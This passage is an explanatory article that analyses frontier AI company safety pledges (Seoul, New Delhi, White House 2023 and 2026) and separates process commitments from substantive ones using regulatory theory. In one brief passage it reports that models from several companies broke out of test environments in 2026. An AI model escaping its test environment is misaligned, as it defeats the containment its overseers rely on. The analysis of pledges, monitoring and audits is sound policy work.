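# Process and substantive commitments in frontier AI company pledges

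## What have frontier AI companies promised at the summits and elsewhere?

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to manage the severe risks of their most capable models. Companies have made some jointly, usually at a government's invitation, and others individually, in documents on their own websites. They began making these commitments in 2023, and by the end of 2026 they had made four main joint pledges, all voluntary, and published at least a dozen company documents.

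Frontier AI companies have made both process and substantive commitments. A process commitment is a promise to carry out a procedure, such as testing a model or publishing a report, whatever the result. A substantive commitment is a promise to maintain a stated safeguard, or to bring about or prevent a stated outcome. For example, a promise to test how much each new model could help someone make biological weapons is a process commitment, while a promise never to release a model that gives such help is substantive. Many pledges mix the two, and a company can carry out every procedure it has promised while its safeguards grow weaker.

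### Basic terms

The usual definition of frontier AI comes from the pledge that companies made at Seoul in 2024, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a full copy of the pledge in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. The threshold rises as models improve, so the pledge does not cover a model released now that is only as strong as the best of 2024.

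A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

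Most frameworks are based on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A safeguard (companies also say "mitigation") is any measure that lowers the risk. Some safeguards, such as filters that block answers on how to grow a pathogen, limit what users can get out of a model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, from theft, because a thief could run the model without any filters.

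In an if-then commitment, a company promises safeguards if a model reaches a certain threshold. For example, under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI would rate a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI would not deploy such a model until safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reached the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

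A system card, or model card, is a report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards, which the company normally publishes at release. It shows outsiders how the company applied the general rule in its framework to that model.

### Four joint pledges

Two of the four pledges came out of the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The White House obtained the other two, each under a different president.

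| Date | Pledge | Companies | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more that September; Apple in 2024 | Voluntary |
| May 21, 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul Commitments) | 16 at first, 20 by February 2025 | Voluntary |
| February 19, 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | At least 11, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Voluntary |
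| September 29, 2026 | White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary, with no enforcement mechanism |

The 2023 pledge to the Biden administration contained eight promises. The companies would test their models before release with help from outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as disease and climate change. The pledge set no thresholds and did not require companies to publish a framework. Companies renewed all eight promises at Seoul as "current best practices".

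Companies went considerably further at Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced commitments with 16 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was unusually broad, with firms from the United States, Canada, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

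The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 7, 2025, before the Paris summit, according to a note on its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counts four additions. Comparing the original 16 names with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies' published policies, suggests that the four were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

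In the New Delhi pledge of February 2026, the companies made two promises on other matters. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) quotes both. They would publish statistics on how people use their systems, drawn from anonymised data, before the next summit, which will take place in Switzerland according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They would also test their models in a selection of languages and cultural settings, but could choose the tools, the benchmarks and the systems to test. The fullest public list of signatories, in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, has seven international companies (the six in the table and Cohere) and four Indian ones: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

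Neither promise covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems, so the New Delhi pledge added nothing to what companies had promised at Seoul about severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, complained to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that delegates had discussed such risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but left them out of the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, however, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, trace the summits' shift in focus from existential risk at Bletchley Park to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

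Severe risk returned to company pledges in September 2026, when President Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page document called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all signatories, had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the pledge to these disclosures.

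Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, according to the extracts in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that ensure it does not hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults
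- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law, but for now the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The article describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and which is stuck in Congress. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the pact was "a start".

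At a further meeting with US officials on December 3, 2026, the accord's signatories agreed to deadlines. According to the Reuters dispatch in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They made a softer commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January.

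### From summit text to company framework

A joint pledge and a company's own framework do different jobs, and the Seoul Commitments show the division of labour most clearly. The Seoul text is in effect an outline for a document that each company then writes for itself. According to AGORA's copy, a company undertakes to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before it deploys them
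- set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, and how it will apply them
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all
- follow what it has written, assign people and money to the task, and report on it publicly.

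The outline gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not specify the capability level at which a threshold must lie. It lists security for unreleased model weights as an example of a safeguard but does not say how strong that security must be. The company decides these matters, and should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards already in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company may also change its approach later if it makes the change public and gives reasons.

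Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, described the companies' task in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as establishing thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". This is a fair description of the most demanding part of the text, though each company sets its own thresholds. The companies promised governments that they would have a framework and follow it, but what the framework protects against, and how well, depends on the company that writes it. Under the White House accord of 2026, each company likewise designs the controls that its auditor will examine.

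Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed the pledge at Seoul, so signing confirmed an existing practice. The pledge prompted most of the other signatories to write a framework, and California law now requires large developers to have one.

In the latest full count, from December 2025, METR found that 12 companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories of the Seoul Commitments had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists the remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index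 Summer 2026* (2026) reported fuller versions of the frameworks from five of the 12 companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

METR checked the 12 documents for nine common elements and found only three in all of them: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a policy for updating the framework. Nine documents have capability thresholds, nine have conditions under which the company would halt deployment, and eight have conditions under which it would halt development.

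Companies' safety frameworks are weak on average. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. It also found that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The gap suggests that much of the weakness is a matter of choice, since at least one company had already adopted each of those better practices.

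At Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework and set thresholds in it, but they could keep that promise while covering different risks. Cohere's framework, as METR summarised it, dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and had no capability thresholds, so it arguably fell short of the promise. Google DeepMind and Meta more clearly kept it. By the end of 2025, both had published a framework with thresholds and conditions for halting. Google DeepMind's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model that works against its developers' intentions). Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta had built a model that could automate AI research, that ability alone would have crossed no threshold in its framework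 and required no additional safeguard, whereas Google DeepMind had a threshold for that case.

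## What separates a process commitment from a substantive one?

Process commitments concern procedures, and substantive ones concern safeguards or outcomes. Many promises mix the language of both, so a useful test is whether the company could remove the safeguard and still keep the promise word for word. If it could, the promise is a process commitment; otherwise, it is substantive.

Suppose a company filters its model's answers to block instructions for growing a pathogen. It has promised to test, before each release, how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results. It then switches the filter off, runs the test and publishes a much worse result. The company has kept its promise. If it had promised to keep the filter on, switching it off would have broken the promise, even if the company reported the change openly.

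Promises about outcomes may not mention any particular safeguard, so the test changes slightly to ask whether the company could keep the promise after letting the outcome happen. For example, a company that promises never to release a model that helps novices make biological weapons may replace its filter with something else, but it breaks the promise if it releases such a model.

### Who sets the content, and who judges?

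A substantive commitment can still demand very little, depending partly on who decides what the promise contains. For example, a promise to keep "adequate" security around model weights is substantive, because a company with no security at all would break it. But if the company also decides what "adequate" means, it can weaken its security considerably and still keep the promise. A government or standards body could set the level instead, or the pledge itself could specify it.

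It also matters who judges whether the company has kept the promise. This may be the company itself, an auditor it pays, a regulator, a court, or members of the public who read what the company publishes.

The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 show how hard it can be for an outsider to judge whether a company has kept its promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the text had no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. So they split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored the 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

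The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The promise hardly applied to some signatories, which largely do not develop models. Others may have protected their weights well but not disclosed it for security reasons. The scores do not distinguish companies that lacked a safeguard from those that had one but published nothing about it, and only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. A substantive commitment therefore usually needs a process commitment beside it, to publish evidence or admit an inspector, so that people outside the company can tell whether the safeguard exists.

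### The Seoul Commitments, paragraph by paragraph

The main part of the Seoul Commitments has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three headings labelled "outcomes". Most of the paragraphs under the first heading contain promises to carry out procedures, although the heading itself, that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", sounds like a promise of results. The table classifies all eight paragraphs, with quotations from AGORA's copy of the text.

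| Paragraph | What the company promises | Kind | Who sets the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To "assess the risks" of its frontier models, including before deployment | Process | The company, which chooses the tests |
| II | To "set out thresholds" for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them | Process | The company, with input from "trusted actors" |
| III | To "articulate" how it will choose and apply safeguards | Process | The company |
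| IV | To "set out explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy" it | Process, with one substantive clause | The company, through its thresholds |
| V | To "continually invest" in its ability to do all this | Process (effort only) | The company, which decides how much to invest |
| VI | To "adhere to" paragraphs I to V and assign people and resources | The same kind as the paragraph in question | The company, through its framework |
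| VII | To "provide public transparency" about how it carries out paragraphs I to VI | Process | The company, which decides what is too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To "explain how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework | Process | The company |

Paragraph VIII is the clearest example, because a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by publishing a statement that it involves none. Even after years of working with outside testers, a company could dismiss them all, update its statement and still keep the promise.

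In Paragraph III, the company promises only to "articulate" how it will choose and apply safeguards, and it may choose weak ones. The paragraph is easy to mistake for a promise of safeguards because it gives examples of them, such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

Paragraph VI partly makes up for this. Once a company describes a safeguard in its framework, switching it off while the framework still requires it would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise to "adhere". The Seoul Commitments can thus produce substantive commitments indirectly, through each company's own document. Those commitments last only as long as the company keeps them there, and the Seoul text allows approaches to "evolve".

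Under paragraph I, a company should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and under paragraph VII it should share more with its home government, again "as appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate in both cases, since none of the eight paragraphs provides for an outside judge.

### The promise to halt

In the last sentence of paragraph IV, the most demanding in the Seoul Commitments, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply safeguards that keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a substantive commitment in form, because a company that released such a model would break it no matter how many reports it had published beforehand.

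How much the sentence requires depends on where the thresholds lie, and under paragraph II each company sets its own. Suppose two companies build equally capable models. Each model could help a novice make a known pathogen but could not help an expert design a new one, and neither company can find a safeguard that works. The more cautious company has set its threshold at helping novices make known pathogens, so it must halt. The other has set its threshold at helping experts design new ones, so it may release its model. If it does, both companies will have kept the same promise, but the public will face the danger that the cautious company avoided.

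The company uses its own judgement again when it compares the model with the threshold. Under paragraph IV, a company should have processes to continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If its tests are poor and it honestly underestimates the risk, it can release a dangerous model and still follow this procedure.

The wording has another gap. The outright promise to halt applies if safeguards "cannot be applied". Read literally, it does not cover a company that could apply an effective safeguard but decides against it because of the cost or delay. That case falls under the processes that the company says it "intend[s] to follow". This reading is legalistic and runs against the paragraph's evident purpose, but anyone who accused a company of breaking its word would have to address it.

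Paragraph II does put some limits on the company. It must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. Its thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. A company that set an absurdly high threshold would have to defend it in public. Once the company has published a clear threshold, its promise to halt is substantive while that threshold remains in place.

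A stronger version of paragraph IV would put the threshold in the pledge itself, for instance by ruling out the release of any model that gives novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Companies would still have to test for this, and might test badly, but they could no longer keep the promise by choosing a convenient threshold.

### The White House and New Delhi pledges

The other three joint pledges also consist mostly of process commitments. The table below gives the 2023 promises in the wording that companies renewed at Seoul. The New Delhi wording comes from Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* and Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four points of the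 September 2026 accord.

| Pledge | Operative words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Process |
| | "work toward information sharing" | Process (effort only) |
| | "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | Process (effort only) in the headline, with substantive detail |
| | "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting" of flaws | Process |
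| | "develop and deploy mechanisms" that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Substantive |
| | "publicly report" what models can and cannot do | Process |
| | "prioritize research" on risks to society | Process (effort only) |
| | "develop and deploy" AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges | Substantive, but about benefits and not safeguards |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "generate evidence that supports policymaking" | Process |
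| | "multilingual and contextual evaluations" | Process |
| White House, September 2026 | "implement robust internal controls" | Process, with a disputed outcome |
| | "empower an internal team" | Process, with a duty to fix faults |
| | "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Process |
| | "designate an independent committee" of the board | Process, with a duty to fix faults |

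The clearest substantive commitment of 2023 is the one on AI-generated audio and images. A company that removed its watermarks and offered no other way to recognise AI-generated content would break it. The promise on model weights is also partly substantive, because the indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the text include allowing only relevant staff to access the weights. A company that gave its whole workforce access to the weights of an unreleased model would break that part, however much it spent on cybersecurity.

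A company could also avoid the 2023 promises if its models fell outside their scope. In July 2023, the promises covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a signatory whose best model trailed the leaders did not have to apply them to any of its models. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in companies behind the frontier, but still left out any new model weaker than one the company already had.

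The New Delhi pledge contains no substantive commitment. A company that tests its model in Hindi keeps the pledge even if the test shows that the model gives dangerous advice.

The September 2026 accord is harder to classify because of its first point. The companies promise to implement controls "to monitor" their models and "to ensure that their models do not hack" into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine treats the words about hacking as a separate duty, which a company violates whenever its model breaks into someone else's system. But grammatically, both phrases describe what the controls are for. On that reading, a company promises only to have robust controls with this aim, and a break-in does not by itself show that it broke its promise. This reading seems better, and it makes the promise much weaker.

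The accord adds an outside auditor, which the Seoul Commitments lack. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard, testing methods or duty to publish the results. The company can choose and pay its own auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. It also argues that audits will assure the public that companies meet "the highest standards of care".

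This goes further than the text supports. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A weak control that works as designed would pass. The Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", and the accord does not specify one.

Still, the accord requires more than paperwork, because the internal team and the board committee must both ensure that the company fixes any faults they learn of. A company that found a broken control and didn't fix it would have broken its promise. However, National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

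The deadlines that the signatories accepted in December 2026 made the procedures more precise but left the substance open. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also agreed to announce, by December 31, a process for implementing the internal controls they had promised. Anyone can check whether a company has announced a process, but the company could announce one without making its models any safer.

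### Hard cases

Some common kinds of promise do not fit neatly into either category.

If-then commitments are substantive, but only after a model reaches the threshold. For example, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model rated "High" for biological risk until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" that risk. While all of its models rate below "High", OpenAI could remove every biological safeguard without breaking this promise. Once a model reaches "High", deploying it without safeguards would break the promise, unless OpenAI judged the remaining risk to be small enough.

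Such a promise also depends on when the company tests. A company that never tests a model never learns that the model has reached the threshold, and so never has to act. The Seoul Commitments require testing before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". If a model became dangerous during training, the company might not find out until it was preparing the release, and by then thieves could have stolen the weights.

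Under a "best practice" clause, what a company has promised depends on its industry's practices. The Seoul clause on "current best practices" sets a minimum by listing the eight promises of 2023, although several of those are promises of effort. Paragraph V is weaker because companies need only "take into account" emerging best practice, and can still reject it after doing so.

Best practice can also weaken. If every leading company dropped a costly safeguard, another company could drop it too and argue that it was still following current practice. Under the September 2026 accord, the signatory companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will write the standards they must follow. This may still raise standards if the more careful companies persuade the others. The Cato Institute suggests that courts could come to treat the result as a standard for the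 whole industry, including companies that never signed.

Promises to invest effort rarely include an amount, so a company that halved its safety budget would still be investing. "Invest", "prioritize", "work toward" and "aim to" all describe what a company puts in. They easily pass the test for process commitments, since a company can invest in a safeguard for years without ever putting it into use. They are also weaker than most process commitments, because an outsider can tell whether a company has published a report but can hardly tell whether it has "prioritized" research. A promise to devote a stated share of computing power to safety research would also be a process commitment, but it would be much easier to check.

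Companies also publish goals that they describe as non-binding, as Anthropic has done in its framework since 2026. Such a goal may have substantive content, such as protecting model weights against a certain kind of attacker by a certain date. But the company does not break a promise by missing it, so the goal is not a commitment of either kind. If the company also promises to report its progress, that promise is a process commitment. Readers can easily confuse the goal with the commitment to report on it, because the goal is usually the more impressive part of the document.

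### Is the difference only one of degree?

One can object that process and substantive commitments differ only in degree, and that most promises lie somewhere between the two. Every procedure has a result, if only a published report or a signed contract with an auditor. And no company can maintain a safeguard without procedures for testing and repairing it. An audit might even count as a safeguard, since it lowers risk when it uncovers faults.

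The objection is right that a process commitment can be stronger than a substantive one. A promise to hire an external auditor by December 31 is a process commitment, but it is specific, and a company that misses the date has clearly broken it. A promise to have "robust" controls sounds more substantive, but a company could call almost any controls robust. A demanding procedure can also protect the public better than a vague safeguard. If a company promised not to release any model without an independent laboratory's approval, the laboratory could insist on safeguards that weren't in the promise.

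But the test still gives a definite answer when applied to a particular safeguard. Suppose a company has a filter against questions about biological weapons but has promised only an audit. It would break its promise by cancelling the audit, but not by removing the filter. Whether the audit is itself a safeguard doesn't matter here, because the question is whether the promise protects the filter. In the case of the independent laboratory, the company could not release a model without the filter unless the laboratory agreed. That promise protects the filter to the extent that the laboratory, as an outside judge, insists on it.

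When a commitment is too vague to classify as process or substantive, clearer wording would usually help. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. "Robust controls" specifies neither, while "access to unreleased weights only for staff on a published list of roles" has a clear goal and suggests what an inspector should look for.

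The distinction also affects what critics can fairly say. If a company removes a safeguard it had promised to maintain, critics can accuse it of breaking its word. If it had promised only to assess and report, and did both, they have to argue that removing the safeguard was dangerous. That is harder for outsiders to show because it depends on technical evidence, most of which the company holds.

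## When is a promised procedure better than a promised safeguard?

A company that has promised only a procedure can drop a safeguard that the public still needs, but it can also replace one that has stopped working. If it had promised that particular safeguard, it would have to keep a useless measure or break its word. Whether this flexibility is worth the risk depends on how quickly the safeguard goes out of date and how far the public can trust the company to choose the replacement. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution faced much the same choice long before AI companies did.

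### Rules on technology, results and planning

A government that wants firms to control a risk can tell them which methods to use, set a result they must achieve, or require them to plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named the planning approach and worked out when it should work better than the alternatives. Management-based regulation requires a firm to make its own plan and, in many cases, to carry it out. The regulator may specify what the plan must cover, in more or less detail, but leaves the firm to choose most of the measures.

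A rule on technology might require a chicken processing plant to chill every carcass to a set temperature. A rule on results might cap the share of carcasses that carry Salmonella. Under management-based regulation, the plant has to work out where bacteria could get in, choose its own controls, write them down and keep records. The first two kinds of rule resemble substantive commitments and the third resembles process commitments, except that a government imposes rules while a company offers pledges.

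The best choice depends mainly on how similar the firms are and how cheaply the regulator can measure results:

| | Firms similar, methods stable | Firms different or methods changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Fix the technology or the result | Fix the result |
| Results costly to measure | Fix the technology | Require planning |

If firms are alike and their methods stay the same, a regulator can find one good method and require it everywhere. If results are easy to measure, it can set a target and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. Neither approach works well when firms differ or change quickly and results are hard to measure. Firms then know far more than the regulator about where the dangers are, and requiring them to plan makes use of that knowledge. Managers may also follow rules they wrote themselves more willingly, and some will find better methods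 than the regulator would have chosen. But as Coglianese and Lazer admit, the same conditions make it hard for a regulator to tell good planning from bad.

### When planning is enough on its own

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan. Once the firm knows what the plan would cost and save, it decides whether to carry the plan out. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

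Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would cost the firm $2 million and help only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to make it. The expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of planning, so the firm is better off not planning.

An AI company has a similar reason to test lightly, or to interpret its results generously, if it has promised costly safeguards for any model found to be dangerous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, as saying that the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a promise to act on test results is worth little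 without some assurance that the tests are rigorous and fairly interpreted.

What a regulator has to enforce depends on what the firm would do anyway:

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Would carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to reveal what the firm found |
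| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. It also seems the closest to severe AI risks. A company that finds its model insulting customers will usually fix the fault out of self-interest, so a promise to look for such faults may be enough. But a filter on biological questions may annoy legitimate researchers and cost the company sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. A promise to test the model gives the company little reason to install the filter.

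In all but the first case, management-based regulation works only if the regulator can penalize firms enough to deter them from skipping the planning or ignoring the plan. No regulator enforces a voluntary pledge. The theory therefore supports an enforced duty to plan, but it supports a company's own process commitments only if something else, such as public criticism or a contract, penalizes the company for breaking them.

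### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Fixed technical requirements are risky because frontier AI changes so fast. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that the companies are best placed to improve them. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, likewise argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

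Differences between companies are a weaker reason for leaving the content open. The American workplace rules on chemical safety that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, from oil companies to public wastewater plants. But only 12 companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, and the leading ones train broadly similar models. Some differences do matter. An output filter can protect a model that runs only on the company's own servers, but does little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filter.

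The small number of companies also makes closer supervision practical. Coglianese and Lazer found that the US Food and Drug Administration, short of resources, checked fish processors' plans only after they had taken effect, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approved them in advance. A regulator could review a dozen AI frameworks in advance far more easily than thousands of factory plans, although it would still need staff who understood the frameworks.

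Results are much harder to measure because the most important one is the absence of a catastrophe, and even a careless company may go years without causing one. Chemical safety has the same problem, since serious accidents are rare at any one plant. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) recommends supplementing the companies' frameworks with other methods of managing catastrophic risk and building them into regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, still found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

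Some parts of the problem are easier to measure than others. An inspector can check who has access to a model's weights, whether a filter is on, and how many of a standard set of attacks it stops. These checks don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, but regulators often have to rely on such indirect measures. Regulators can also combine different kinds of rule. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, sets limits on E. coli and Salmonella alongside its planning requirements for meat plants.

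An AI pledge could likewise use different kinds of commitments for different risks. It could fix who may access unreleased weights, since a similar restriction would suit most companies that keep their weights private. For the biological filter, it could set a result, such as the share of test attacks the filter must stop, and let the company choose the method. For misalignment, which is much harder to measure, it might specify only how the company must investigate. Frontier AI thus partly meets the conditions for required planning, and the case for leaving a pledge's content open is strongest for risks that have neither a settled safeguard nor a good test.

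### Specific rules and broad principles

Schuett and colleagues ask the related question of how specific the requirements on AI companies should be. They contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models according to a set protocol. This contrast is about how precise a requirement is, whereas the one between substantive and process commitments is about whether it concerns an outcome or a procedure. The principle in their example is a vague requirement about an outcome, and the rule is a precise requirement about a procedure.

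Specific rules give companies more certainty than principles do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date, and companies are tempted to do only what the wording requires. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleanly during official tests but polluted far more on the road. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they shift part of the responsibility to the company, so it may be unclear who is to blame if the company's interpretation proves inadequate.

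Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, ensure that regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply them, and urgently build expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific as good practice emerges. They note that American nuclear regulation moved the other way, shifting towards principles from the 1990s after detailed requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, whereas AI regulators know less.

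This argument supports flexible law but gives little support to voluntary pledges. Schuett and colleagues assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest and advise governments not to rely on self-regulation. Market pressure will probably lead companies to spend too little on safety. An accident could also do more damage than the company could pay for. Democratic governments also ought to have a say in how companies develop such an important technology.

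### A worked example

Suppose a company can either promise to keep a particular safeguard or promise only to review its safeguards and publish the result. The second promise leaves open which safeguards the company will keep.

A company that promises a specific safeguard may have to keep it after it no longer fits. If the chance of this is p and the loss from keeping the safeguard anyway is W, the expected loss is p × W. A company that promises only a procedure may drop a safeguard the public still needs. If the chance of this is q and the resulting damage is D, the expected loss is q × D. Promising the safeguard is better when p × W is smaller than q × D.

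The numbers below are invented, and the units don't matter. W is 5 and D is 20 throughout.

| Situation | Loss from fixed promise | Loss from open promise |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fairly likely to last (p = 0.4, q = 0.2) | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Safeguard likely to go out of date (p = 0.9, q = 0.2) | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Safeguard fairly likely to last, but outsiders watch the company closely (p = 0.4, q = 0.05) | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 |

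If q is 0.2, the two promises are equally good when p is 0.8. When p is lower, the fixed promise is better, even if the safeguard will probably go out of date, because dropping a needed safeguard would do four times as much damage as keeping a useless one. Close outside scrutiny can reverse this result even if the technology does not change.

The calculation so far assumes that the company keeps its fixed promise. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that it breaks the promise while the public still needs the safeguard. This adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the loss from the fixed promise. In the first row, each promise would then have a loss of 4, so the fixed one would have no advantage. A fixed promise is therefore useful only to the extent that it is harder for the company to break than an open promise is to revise.

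For frontier AI, all four quantities are in dispute:

- p depends on the safeguard. A particular filter may be obsolete within a year, but the need to keep thieves away from model weights will probably last. A promise about a result also tends to last longer than one about a method.
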